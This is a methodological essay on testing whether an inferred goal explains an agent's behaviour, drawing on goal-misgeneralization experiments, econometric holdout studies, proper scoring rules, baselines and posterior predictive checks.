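How often an agent gets a relocated coin is a poor test of whether it wants the coin, because the coin often lies on its way. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the relocated coin in 59.13% of levels, while a policy that only cycled through moving right, jumping right and moving right-down got it in 55.50%. The paper plausibly attributes the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Its agent ran right past the coin, so the informative decisions are those where getting the coin requires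 a detour.

The results also apply only to the agent tested. Langosco and colleagues found that agents missed the coin much less often when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later collected them anywhere. The same held-out levels can therefore refute "it wants the coin" for one agent and support it for another with nearly the same training.

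A new layout can separate an object's features from each other, as well as the object from its position. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so color mattered more than shape. In another maze, the agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, and the researchers reversed the ratio for the test. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

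Sometimes neither of two goals is right by itself. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it, sometimes to the top-right corner, and in some mazes to neither.

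Mini and colleagues chose their test cases well. From 10,000 random mazes, they discarded those in which the paths to the cheese and the corner never diverge, since the network's route through such a maze doesn't reveal which one it is heading for. They also discarded mazes with the cheese in the region where it was placed during training. For the remaining 5,239, they repeatedly fitted a statistical model to 80% of the mazes and used it to try to predict whether the network would reach the cheese in the other 20%.

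Always predicting that the network would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. These were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance between the cheese and the point where the paths diverge, measured both in steps and in a straight line. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues.

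Straight-line distance to the cheese helped to predict the network's choice even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps. A single reward function that values both places and discounts later rewards could also explain why nearby cheese is more attractive, but it doesn't explain this result. Such an agent's choice should depend on the number of steps, and a planner that knows the maze has no reason to be drawn to cheese that is close by but behind a wall. The three-distance model is a regression with no planner, so it predicts which place the network will reach but not its individual moves.

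When an inferred goal fails to predict an agent's behavior in a new layout, the agent may be pursuing something else, or it may have stopped functioning. Langosco and colleagues tried to tell these apart in a small grid world. They calculated how probable a path would be if it came from an agent heading for some square, averaged over all possible goal squares, and how probable it would be if it came from a policy with no goal. A path that ran to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. A path that got stuck when the starting point moved had a probability of only 0.07. The calculation separated the two cases, but they warn that it quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

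### Changing the costs and the rules

A reward function that describes an agent's goal should still predict the agent's behavior when the best way to reach that goal changes. Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021) build a method on this idea in *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*. In their introductory example, they infer the reward at each location in a maze from an agent's movements. They then compute how the agent should move after the walls shift, or after an increase in the "coding cost", a penalty on policies that depend closely on the agent's situation.

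Chalk and colleagues treated each neuron in a simulated network as an agent that decides whether to fire and earns a reward that depends on the state of the whole network. One network of eight neurons learned to fire exactly two spikes for one input and six for another. They inferred its reward from its activity and predicted how the activity would change if one input became more common or if some cells disappeared. The predictions became more accurate as they used more data to infer the reward. Their baseline was the original activity, which amounts to predicting no change. Any test of this kind should include that baseline.

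A second network shows why such tests are useful. It had 12 neurons in a ring and earned a reward when exactly four adjacent neurons were active. Chalk and colleagues inferred the reward under three different assumptions about its form. All three inferred rewards matched the true reward reasonably well, on average, over the states the network visited. But when they optimized the network again with a higher coding cost, only two of the three predicted its new activity. The one that failed assumed that the reward depends only on how many neurons are active. It probably did well at first because the network spent most of its time in states with four adjacent neurons active, so the number of active neurons was almost enough to determine the reward.

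All of this was simulated, and the networks adapted fully because Chalk and colleagues optimized them again for the new conditions. They acknowledge that real networks may adapt only in part. A tester who predicts full adaptation would then see errors even with the right reward. (Theorists have also derived bounds on how badly an inferred reward can mislead in a changed environment.)

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, since it would not grow if the pipe were wider. No amount of watching the rock in the original pipe could show this.

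Their example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If the cheese is now usually on the left and the mouse knows it, a mouse that wants cheese should switch to left. So would a mouse that follows the rule "step toward the usual place of the cheese", so this change doesn't separate the goal from the rule.

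Changing the ice does separate them. Suppose the cheese is again on the right 90% of the time, but the mouse now slips the wrong way three times out of four. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.70. A mouse that wants cheese and understands the ice should step away from the side where the cheese usually is, whereas a mouse that follows the rule should keep stepping toward that side.

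The prediction depends on whether the mouse knows about the change. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions made before the agent settles on a policy, to which it can adapt, from those made afterwards, to which it cannot. The tester could keep the new ice in place for many trials and measure the mouse's choices once it has stopped learning. Changing the ice without warning for a single trial would show only what the old policy does in the new conditions. A commenter on the paper's online summary objects that the distinction is less clear for people and other reflective agents, who can change their whole policy after one event. For such agents, the tester needs evidence of what they knew when they made each choice.

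The distinction matters especially for neural networks. Kenton and colleagues point out that most policies trained by reinforcement learning would adapt to a change in the effects of their actions only if they were retrained. By their definition, the training process and the policy together are an agent, but the frozen policy alone generally is not. They treat thermostats the same way. If a heater started to cool the room, an existing thermostat would keep working as before, although its designers would have built it differently had they known.

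A tester therefore has to say which system the goal attribution is about. If the network gets more training after the change, the test also concerns the training process. If the network stays frozen and the tester secretly swaps its controls, a failure shows that the goal attribution doesn't extend to the swapped controls, but it reveals little about which goal best describes the network's behavior under the controls it learned.

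### Holdouts in economics

Economists have faced the same problem for decades, because they often want to predict how people will respond to a policy that doesn't exist yet. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, applied what amounts to IRL to a single person, Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher decided whether to replace the engine in each of 104 buses. Rust assumed Zurcher was minimizing costs over time and inferred the costs from these decisions.

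The data contained 8,156 monthly observations but only 60 engine replacements, so a model that always predicted "keep the engine" would have been right about 99.3% of the time. Rust compared a forward-looking model of Zurcher with a shortsighted one, in which he replaces an engine only when its current running costs exceed the cost of replacing it. The forward-looking model fit significantly better, and *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, a later replication that corrected data-processing problems, got essentially the same p-values. But the forward-looking model improved the log score by an average of less than 0.001 per observation.

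The two models differ much more at high mileage. For a bus that has gone 450,000 miles since its last engine replacement, the forward-looking model gives a monthly replacement probability of about 7%, compared with over 20% for the shortsighted one. Rust had very few observations beyond 300,000 miles, so a random holdout would have consisted almost entirely of cases in which the models nearly agree, which do little to show which model is better.

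The same gap in the data left the shape of the cost function uncertain. A quadratic and a cubic fit about equally well. With the cubic, the probability of replacement rises sharply after 300,000 miles, while with the quadratic it starts to fall after 350,000. Rust rejected the quadratic because he believed that the probability should never fall. He rejected the cubic after talking to Zurcher, who was shown several curves and picked those that level off at about 7 or 8%. Zurcher's account of his own behavior is useful evidence, but it is not held-out behavior. When Rust made the reward more flexible by letting costs vary with mileage in any way, the forward-looking and shortsighted models fit exactly equally well, so the data could no longer be used to tell whether Zurcher looked ahead.

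One solution is to hold out people who live under different rules. *Exploring the Usefulness of a Non-Random Holdout Sample for Model Validation* (Keane and Wolpin, 2005) reviews earlier studies that tested forecasts against a change in circumstances. Daniel McFadden, for example, forecast how many people would use the San Francisco Bay Area's new rail system before it opened, then compared the forecast with actual use. Keane and Wolpin argue that the more the old and new conditions differ, the less likely a forecast is to succeed by chance. Since such changes are rare, they propose holding out the part of the existing data that comes from a very different policy regime.

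They modeled young women's decisions about school, work, marriage, pregnancy and welfare, assuming that each woman maximizes her expected lifetime utility. They fitted the model to data from California, Michigan, New York, North Carolina and Ohio, and held out Texas, where welfare was much less generous. A woman with one child and no other income received an average of $377 a month in Texas, compared with $654 in Michigan. For comparison, they also fitted four purely statistical models, which relate choices to circumstances without explicitly modeling planning.

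All five models fit the original states about equally well. In Texas, however, one of the statistical models had a typical error of over 80 percentage points in predicting the share of white women on welfare, compared with 1 point for a closely related version. The extra variables in both versions had improved the fit to the original states by a statistically significant amount, so the usual test on the original data did not reveal the problem.

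The planning model did reasonably well in Texas, but slightly worse overall than the three remaining statistical models. Keane and Wolpin still preferred it after using each model to predict what would happen if the other five states adopted Texas's lower benefits. The statistical model that had done best in Texas predicted that the cut would greatly increase welfare use and reduce work. A version using each state's average benefit, instead of a separate term for each state, predicted that employment among white women in their late twenties would rise by 12.2 percentage points while welfare use fell by only 3.8. The planning model predicted modest changes in the expected directions. This is a reasonable argument for the planning model, but it rests on what Keane and Wolpin found plausible, since nobody observed the five states under Texas's rules.

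The women in Texas were also different people from those in the other states, so the test concerns a model of a population. The equivalent test for one agent would hold out a period when that agent faced different rules. A study of retirement that Keane and Wolpin cite comes closer. It fitted several models to workers at a single firm, then predicted how a temporary pension offer would affect retirement there.

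### Keeping the answers out of the model

To prevent leakage, no held-out action may influence the model before the model has assigned that action a probability. This general rule covers the reward, the planner, β, the choice of features and the choice of which candidates to test.

Keane and Wolpin broke this rule in one place, as they disclose in a footnote. The statistical model that best predicted the Texas data included a separate term for each state. The original data contained no Texans, so they estimated the Texas term from the Texas data and kept everything else fixed. That term could absorb any general tendency of Texan women to choose one option more than the model would otherwise predict. The model's narrow advantage over the planning model is therefore weak evidence.

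Even one adjustment made after seeing the held-out moves can hide a failure, as tuning β on them can. Lowering the habit's probability of going right from 0.9 to 0.7 after seeing the last corridor layout would raise its score there from −0.765, which is worse than guessing, to −0.611, which is better.

Leakage can also enter through the description of the state. If a tracking program smooths an animal's position over several video frames, the recorded position before a turn depends partly on where the animal went afterwards. The direction an animal is facing may also reveal a turn that has already begun. Leakage has affected at least one published model of mouse behavior. A tester can check for it by changing the held-out actions in the data file while leaving everything before them unchanged. The probabilities the model assigns to the actions available at that moment should stay the same.

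The hardest leak to notice comes through the researcher's own choices. Someone who tries 20 reward functions and reports the one with the best held-out score has used the held-out behavior to choose the reward. The tester can avoid this by dividing the data into three parts, using the first to fit each candidate, the second to choose among them, and the third to score the chosen one once. If the claim is about new layouts or rules, the third part should contain layouts or rules that aren't in the other two.

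Holding data out leaves less for inferring the reward. Schorfheide and Wolpin (2013), in *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out*, note that this is suboptimal because an ideal Bayesian would use all the data. They show that it can still be justified when researchers might search through the data for a model that fits. That risk is high with goal attributions, because it is easy to invent a reward function for behavior one has already seen. After the test, the tester can refit the reward to all the data to make better predictions, but testing the refitted reward requires new behavior.

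## Scoring the predictions: measures, baselines and ceilings

After the model assigns a probability to every available action in the held-out cases, the tester compares those probabilities with what the agent did. The most obvious measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of decisions in which the agent took the action the model rated most probable. This measure ignores how high that probability was, which can matter a great deal.

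In MacDermott and colleagues' example, the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, and the cheese is equally likely to be on the mouse's left or right. Each row below shows a model that assigns a different probability to the mouse going toward the cheese.

| Probability given to "toward the cheese" | Top-1 accuracy | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (chance) | 50% | −0.693 | 0.250 |
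| 0.51 | 80% | −0.681 | 0.244 |
| 0.8 | 80% | −0.500 | 0.160 |
| 0.9 | 80% | −0.545 | 0.170 |
| 0.99 | 80% | −0.929 | 0.196 |

The log score is the average log of the probability predicted for each action taken, so higher is better. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. With more than two actions, the tester adds up the squares for all of them. Both scores are best at 0.8, the mouse's actual rate, while top-1 accuracy is the same for the last four models.

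### Why the score should be proper

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probabilities they actually believe. The log score has this property. If the mouse goes toward the cheese with probability q and the model says p, the expected log score is

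q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The slope of the expected log score in the predicted probability p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), where q is the true probability. The slope is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above q, so the score peaks at p = q. Top-1 accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, since exaggerating a probability doesn't lower the score as long as the top-ranked action stays the same.

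Some natural-looking scores reward overconfidence. If we average the probabilities given to the actions taken, without the logarithm, the 0.8 model gets 0.68 and the overconfident 0.99 model gets 0.79. The score also matters when the tester chooses β for a model built from a reward and a planner. Maximizing this average would push β to infinity, and maximizing top-1 accuracy would leave every positive β tied.

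Proper scores can still rank models differently when all the models are somewhat wrong, even with unlimited data (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). In the table, the 0.99 model does better than chance on the Brier score but worse than chance on the log score, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. The tester should therefore choose the score in advance. The log score is a good default because it is the log likelihood divided by the number of decisions, but a tester who uses it should ensure that no possible action gets a probability of zero. If the two scores rank models differently, the likely cause is a few near-zero probabilities, and those decisions are worth examining individually.

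A model is calibrated if the actions to which it gives a probability of 0.7 happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A model can easily be calibrated with little information about the agent. For example, a model that always gives "left" a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for our mouse, because the cheese is on the left half the time.

Waghmare and Ziegel describe a way to split a proper score into three parts: how unpredictable the outcomes are overall, how well the forecasts discriminate between cases, and how miscalibrated they are. For the 0.9 model the split is

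−0.545 = −0.693 + 0.193 − 0.044

Without other information, the mouse's left and right turns are as unpredictable as a coin toss, which gives a baseline score of −0.693. Knowing where the cheese is raises the score by 0.193, and overconfidence lowers it by 0.044. Separating these two effects can help locate a fault. If a model discriminates well but is overconfident, a lower β may fix it. If it barely discriminates, no value of β will help, and either the goal or some other part of the planner is probably wrong.

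### Single steps and whole trajectories

Suppose a path has 19 steps along corridors and one at a junction. A model that gets every corridor step right and the junction wrong has a top-1 accuracy of 95%, yet it predicts the wrong destination every time. Scoring the destination, or the junctions separately, is more informative in such cases.

The log score works better for sequences, provided that each prediction takes the earlier steps into account, because the log probabilities of the steps then add up to the log probability of the whole path. This advantage is lost with a model that ignores earlier steps, such as Shimi's averaged mixture of trained agents.

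The same problem arises in chess research. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticizes move accuracy because it penalizes natural human variation and doesn't measure consistency over the long run. The paper models 16 world champions by adapting a network trained on human games. Adding a limited search for good moves lowered the network's accuracy but brought its style closer to the champions', as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. But a model can match an overall distribution without getting any particular decision right, so this kind of measure should supplement the log score, not replace it.

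### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues call their measure of goal-directedness maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Written out for a series of decisions, it is

MEG = max over β of E[ Σₜ ( log π_β(aₜ|sₜ) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π_β is the Boltzmann-type policy for the proposed goal, n is the number of available actions, and E is the expectation over what the system actually does. For sequences of decisions, the policy uses "soft" Q-values, which replace the value of the best later action with a smoothed maximum over the values of all later actions. For the 80% mouse, the formula gives the 0.19 reported earlier.

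Fitting β makes the score independent of the reward's scale. If we fixed β at 1, with utilities of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the policy would give the cheese a probability of 0.88 and score −0.527. Doubling the utilities to +2 and −2 would raise the probability to 0.98 and lower the score to −0.818, which is worse than chance, although the goal is the same. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, doubling the utilities would improve the score from −0.13 to −0.018. When we fit β, it halves as the utilities double, so the policy and its score stay the same.

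MacDermott and colleagues show that the slope of the score with respect to β is the utility the system achieves minus the utility the model policy achieves. The best β is therefore the one at which both achieve the same utility, which here averages 0.6 per trial.

Because β can be negative, avoiding a goal scores as high as pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that avoidance is equally unlikely to be an accident, but they suggest optionally making the measure negative when the system earns less than a random policy would. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* uses a similar signed measure, where 0 means random performance and negative values mean worse than random. A tester who claims that the mouse wants the cheese should require β to be positive.

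MEG can never be negative, because it fits β to the same behavior it scores. To make a held-out version, the tester fits β to the training trajectories, freezes it, and computes the average gain over chance on the held-out ones. Suppose the mouse went toward the cheese in 18 of 20 training trials. The best β is about 1.10, which gives the cheese a probability of 0.9. If the mouse goes toward the cheese in 80% of the held-out trials, the average log score is −0.545, a gain of 0.148 over chance. The most any model could gain on those trials is 0.193, so the fitted model achieves 77% of the possible gain. If the mouse had gone toward the cheese in all 20 training trials, the best β would have been infinite, and a single held-out miss would have sent the log score to minus infinity. A cap on β, or a prior over it, prevents this.

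MEG can be low even when the goal is right. MacDermott and colleagues computed it for optimal policies in a grid world with a cliff, varying the goal region's length from one to four squares. MEG with respect to the true reward fell as the region grew, because more policies do well when the task is easier. When they searched over many possible utility functions instead, MEG stayed high, because the policies headed for the nearest goal squares and so appeared to be pursuing a narrower goal. MEG also depends on which variables the goal is defined over. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the set of utility functions over its own actions is rich enough, so the goal should be defined over the actions' effects.

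### What the score has to beat

Chance is the weakest baseline. It gives every available action the same probability, so its log score is −ln n.

Action frequencies are usually harder to beat than chance. The tester counts how often the agent took each action in the training data and uses those proportions as the prediction in every situation. Gneiting and Raftery describe the equivalent in weather forecasting, which predicts the temperature on a given date from the historical record for that date. In the bus-engine data from Madison, a model that gives replacement its average frequency every month scores about −0.043, compared with −0.693 for a coin toss. A theory of Harold Zurcher's goals that scored −0.05 would predict far better than the coin toss but worse than the model that uses only the average replacement rate.

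Rival goals are the next baseline. A wrong goal can beat both chance and action frequencies just because it overlaps with the real one, as reaching a coin overlaps with reaching the end of a corridor when the coin is there. Each rival should get the same choice of planners and the same procedure for fitting β, since otherwise one goal may predict better just because it was tuned more.

The most demanding baseline is usually a behavioral clone. It should have the same training data as the goal model and the same information when it predicts. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, report a large comparison of this kind. They built nine test sets from games on the chess website Lichess, each with about 500,000 positions, for players of different strengths. They discarded opening moves, which players often memorize, and moves made with under 30 seconds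 left. Their clone, Maia, is a neural network trained on human games that predicts the next move without search.

Maia predicted 46–52% of moves, at least as many as any engine that plays to win. The engines included 15 versions of Stockfish, a leading chess program, each limited to searching a different distance ahead. The strongest versions best predicted players of almost every strength, even fairly weak ones, so weakening Stockfish in this way didn't make it more human. Limited lookahead did help Kim and colleagues predict pedestrians, so whether it helps seems to depend on the task. A newer version of the clone, Maia-3, predicts 57.1% of moves, according to *Amadeus* (2026).

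These figures are for top-1 accuracy, which suits engines that output a single move. It may also understate how well they predict, because an engine's second choice is often nearly as good as its first. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), which clones individual players from small numbers of games, also reports perplexity, the exponential of minus the log score. Perplexity can be read as the effective number of equally likely options. For the 80% mouse, perplexity is 2 under chance and 1.65 under the best model.

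### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* compares goal-based and goal-free descriptions directly. Its test system is a triangle that moves around a small grid with four colored balloons. Described as an agent, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons and sometimes errs. Described as a device, it follows a rule that depends only on its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it. There are about 10¹⁴ such rules if we leave out random errors.

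Each description averages over its own possibilities: the four goals and all error rates for agents, and all the rules with their error rates for devices. This gives the probability of the whole trajectory under each description. With equal prior odds, Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | trajectory) = P(trajectory | agent) / (P(trajectory | agent) + P(trajectory | device))

The averaging penalizes flexibility, since a description that allows for many behaviors can't give a high probability to any one of them. It also makes this a kind of prediction test, because the log probability of the trajectory is the sum of the log scores for predicting each step from the earlier ones.

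| Trajectory | Log probability, device | Log probability, agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | −18.0 | −37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | −18.2 | −11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | −83.5 | −72.0 | Agent |
| Follows the walls | −20.1 | −45.6 | Device |
| Changes its target partway | −64.5 | −30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | −141.6 | −144.1 | Device (92%) |

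The triangle that changes its target counts as an agent only because the goal-based description allowed its goal to change. When the goal was fixed, that description's log probability was −92.1, well below the device description's.

A purely relative comparison can hide the failure of both descriptions, as it does for the random trajectory. Chance gives each of the four moves a probability of 0.25, so its log probability for 100 steps is −138.6, which is better than either description's. Without this baseline, "92% device" could be mistaken for a finding about the triangle.

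Shimi praises the paper as a first step but criticizes it on several points. Shimi argues that the experiments work because the researchers picked the four goals by hand, and that a search over all reward functions would turn up spurious ones that reward exactly the path the system took. The paper proposes a prior that penalizes complicated goals, but Shimi finds the size of the penalty arbitrary. Both points seem right, and held-out trajectories would help with the spurious goals. Shimi also worries that trivial goals, such as a constant reward, would always predict best because they make every policy optimal. This objection is wrong because the paper's formula divides the probability equally among tied actions, so a constant reward predicts no better than chance.

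Shimi's last objection is that random slips are a poor model of mistakes. An average chess player is obviously trying to win, but loses to a grandmaster because of limited skill and false beliefs about the position. The engines predicted human moves less well than Maia did, which supports this objection.

### The best achievable score

For the 80% mouse, the ceiling on the log score is −0.500, the average score of a predictor that knows the mouse's exact probabilities. With software agents, the tester can estimate the ceiling by running the agent many times from the same state. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* gathers suitable data, estimating a model's action probabilities from how often it takes each action across all its runs on the same grid. It finds that the model's choices become more variable as grids get larger and more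 cluttered. This lowers the ceiling, so the same log score would be more impressive on a larger grid.

Estimating the ceiling from only a few runs makes an agent look more predictable than it is. With five trials of the 80% mouse, the apparent ceiling averages −0.38, because the mouse will sometimes make the same choice all five times. Measured against −0.38, even a perfect model would appear to capture only 62% of the attainable gain. Estimating the frequencies from some runs and scoring them on others makes the agent look less predictable than it is, so the two estimates roughly bracket the true ceiling. The ceiling is harder to estimate for people and animals, because they remember the previous trial.

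Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, combine the baseline and the ceiling in a single number:

completeness = (error of baseline − error of model) / (error of baseline − lowest achievable error)

The 77% for the mouse model above is a completeness calculated with the log score instead of the error. To estimate the lowest achievable error, Fudenberg and colleagues use a lookup table that predicts the average response to each case in the training data. In one application, 179 students stated the sure payment they considered as good as each of 50 lotteries. The baseline, which predicts that the payment will equal the lottery's expected value, had a mean squared error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, which lets people distort probabilities, still had an error of 67.38, but the table's error was 65.58. The theory therefore achieved 95%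 of the table's improvement over the baseline, which makes it 95% complete. Expected utility theory, with an error of 99.67, was only 11% complete.

Completeness can also correct a misleading comparison of error rates. Fudenberg and colleagues tested a model that predicts how people play unfamiliar games by assuming that more sophisticated players respond to less sophisticated ones. It mispredicted 49% of choices in one set of games and 44% in another. But choices in the second set were also more predictable, and the model's completeness was about the same in both, at 68% in the first and 67% in the second.

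The ceiling depends on the information the model is given. The lottery table pools all the students, so differences between them count as noise. A test of one person's goals needs a ceiling for that person, because a theory that is 95% complete for the pool could be far less complete for any individual. When states rarely repeat, a lookup table is useless for estimating the ceiling, but the score of a good clone gives a lower bound.

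Gneiting and Raftery warn that ratios of this form are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is. It is safer to fit and choose models with the log score and use completeness only to report the result.

### Goals that permit almost anything

Sometimes a goal predicts a set of acceptable actions and says nothing about their probabilities, as when any step along a shortest path will do. A goal that permits everything is then never wrong. Selten (1989), in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, examines a simple correction:

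m = r − a

The score is m = r − a, where r is the hit rate, the share of predictions that come true, and a is the area, the share of all possible outcomes that the theory permits. A reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal, so r and a are both 1 and m is 0. Suppose one goal permits two of the four moves in every state and the agent makes one of them 90% of the time, while another permits a single move, which the agent makes 60% of the time. The more permissive goal scores slightly higher, at 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.40 against 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35. Selten shows that a few plausible axioms select r − a, up to a change of scale, over alternatives such as r/a.

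A model that assigns probabilities doesn't need this correction, because spreading probability over many actions already lowers its log score. But it can still be flexible in another way if the tester may choose among many rewards, and Selten's measure can't detect this. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) points out that a theory with a few adjustable numbers covers a vanishingly small share of all possible predictions, so its area is zero however flexible it is.

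*How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) instead measures restrictiveness, which is how badly a theory fits made-up behavior. A tester can do the same for goals by generating random policies and fitting the whole family of reward functions to each. If the family fits these policies almost as well as it fits the real agent, a good fit is weak evidence that the agent has any of those goals.

Einsiedler goes further by taking each theory's parameters from values that earlier studies support, with no fitting to the data under evaluation. Prospect theory keeps 66% of the completeness it has when fitted to the lottery data, and expected utility keeps 85%. Disappointment aversion keeps 3%, so nearly all of its apparent success came from fitting. For a goal attribution, the equivalent is to write down the reward and β from earlier evidence before collecting any new behavior.

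### When a clone beats the goal model

Chess players want to win, and Maia's success doesn't show otherwise. The engines are built with the right goal, or close to it, but they model wrongly how people pursue it. A clone's better score shows that the agent's behavior contains regularities that this combination of reward and planner misses, not that the agent has no goal. The clone may even have learned something about the goal, since Maia's training games came from people who were trying to win.

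When the clone predicts better than the goal model, how much that matters depends on the size of the gap. If the goal model captures 70% of the attainable gain and the clone 75%, the goal accounts for most of what is predictable. If the figures are 20% and 75%, the agent is quite predictable, but the proposed goal accounts for little of that predictability, at least with that planner.

One useful follow-up is to train a second clone that also receives the goal model's Q-values as input. If it predicts held-out behavior better than the original clone, the goal carries information that the original had not learned from the record. Another is to repeat the comparison between the goal model and the original clone in new layouts or under new rules. A clone that has memorized habits should predict poorly there, while the right goal with a decent planner should still predict well. If the clone still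 predicts better, the tester should try the other planners chosen in advance, and should give up the goal if none of them predicts as well as the clone.

If the goal model and the clone predict equally well, the result favors the goal model, because it has far fewer parameters and makes predictions about situations the clone has never seen. If the goal model predicts better, the result is harder to interpret, because the clone may have had too little data. Training the clone on a quarter, half and all of the data will show whether it is still improving with more data.

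### How certain is the difference?

The tester should put the uncertainty interval around the difference between two models' scores, because separate intervals for each model can hide a real difference. In the lottery study, the standard errors were 4.49 for prospect theory and 3.00 for the lookup table, both larger than the gap of 1.80 between the scores. But both models were scored on the same answers, so unusually erratic answers would have worsened both scores, and the difference may be known much more precisely than either score.

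To account for the dependence between steps, the tester adds up the difference in log score within each held-out trajectory. They then draw as many trajectories as there were originally, at random with replacement, and recompute the average difference per step. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages forms the interval. The tester also has to recompute the baseline and the ceiling in each repetition. The standard errors in the lottery study don't reflect this kind of dependence. They come from ten random subsets of the answers, and each student gave about 50 answers, so the subsets share students.

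If the mouse's trials were independent, about 33 would put the expected advantage of the 0.8 model over chance two standard errors from zero. Separating the 0.8 model from the 0.9 model would take about 210. But if the mouse does ten trials a day and the score differences within a day have a correlation of 0.2, perhaps because it is hungrier on some days than on others, both numbers grow by a factor of 2.8, to about 93 and 600 trials.

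The interval applies only to new trajectories from the same agent in the same kind of situation, and it is calculated with the fitted reward held fixed. With fewer than about ten trajectories, resampling tends to give intervals that are too narrow, so listing the difference for each trajectory is more honest.

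## Bayesian checks of an inferred reward

The candidate with the best score may still describe the agent badly. For example, in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had language models play 150 rounds of the inspection game as the employee, against a computer program as the employer. The employee chooses whether to work or shirk while the employer chooses whether to inspect. Sohail and colleagues then fitted three learning models to the choices, along with a fourth in which each player works at a fixed rate. They compared the four by approximate leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates how well a model predicts choices it wasn't fitted to.

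For DeepSeek with an ordinary prompt, the winner was a reinforcement-learning model, in which the player learns the value of working and shirking from its own payoffs. Its log score works out to about −0.05 per choice, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. But when Sohail and colleagues simulated whole games with the winning model, the simulated players worked in 66% of rounds, while the real ones worked in 1.4%. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 59% and 4.8%.

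The simulation revealed a problem that the score did not, because the two use different histories. For the score, the fitted model predicts each choice from the real history, in which DeepSeek had nearly always shirked, so "shirk again" is a safe prediction. In a simulation, each choice depends on earlier simulated choices. The simulated players gradually became more likely to work, probably because they occasionally worked, earned points for it and then worked more often. The game fixes the payoffs, so the fault here is in the planner, but an inferred reward can fail in the same way.

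### Simulating the agent

A predictive check for an inferred reward has five steps:

1. Draw a reward function from the posterior distribution, along with a value of β if that is uncertain too.
2. Use the planner to turn this reward into a policy for the held-out situations.
3. Simulate as many trajectories as the agent produced there, from the same starting points, letting each simulated action determine the next state.
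4. Compute a chosen feature of the simulated trajectories, such as the number of detours.
5. Repeat all this several thousand times, then find the share of simulated values that are at least as large as the agent's real value.

This share is the check's p-value. If it is close to 0 or 1, the model rarely behaves like the agent in this respect.

The simulated behavior follows the posterior predictive distribution:

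p(y_rep | y_obs) = ∫ p(y_rep | R) p(R | y_obs) dR

Here y_obs is the behavior used to infer the reward, R is a reward function, and y_rep is one complete simulated record. With a short list of candidate rewards, the integral becomes a sum. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *KD-BIRL* for keeping the whole posterior instead of a single best reward, because several rewards often explain the same demonstrations equally well and a single estimate hides the uncertainty from limited data.

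Suppose the posterior probability is 70% for "the mouse prefers cheese" and 30% for "the mouse prefers crumbs". In each of ten new trials, the mouse chooses between the two foods, and under either reward it chooses the food it prefers with probability 0.9. The table shows the probability of two results under three methods of prediction.

| Way of predicting | Cheese in 0–2 trials | Cheese in 4–6 trials |
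|---|---|---|
| Use only the most probable reward | under 0.0001% | 1.3% |
| Draw one reward for each simulated record | 28% | 1.3% |
| Average the two policies at every choice | 0.4% | 44% |

If the mouse chooses cheese only once, a tester who kept only the best reward would conclude that the whole model had failed. But the full posterior allowed for this result, so the tester should update it in favor of crumbs. Averaging over the rewards at every choice makes the opposite mistake, much as Shimi's averaged mixture does, because it predicts a mouse with no strong preference, which neither reward describes. The tester should instead draw one reward for each simulated record and keep it throughout.

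### Features that expose a wrong goal
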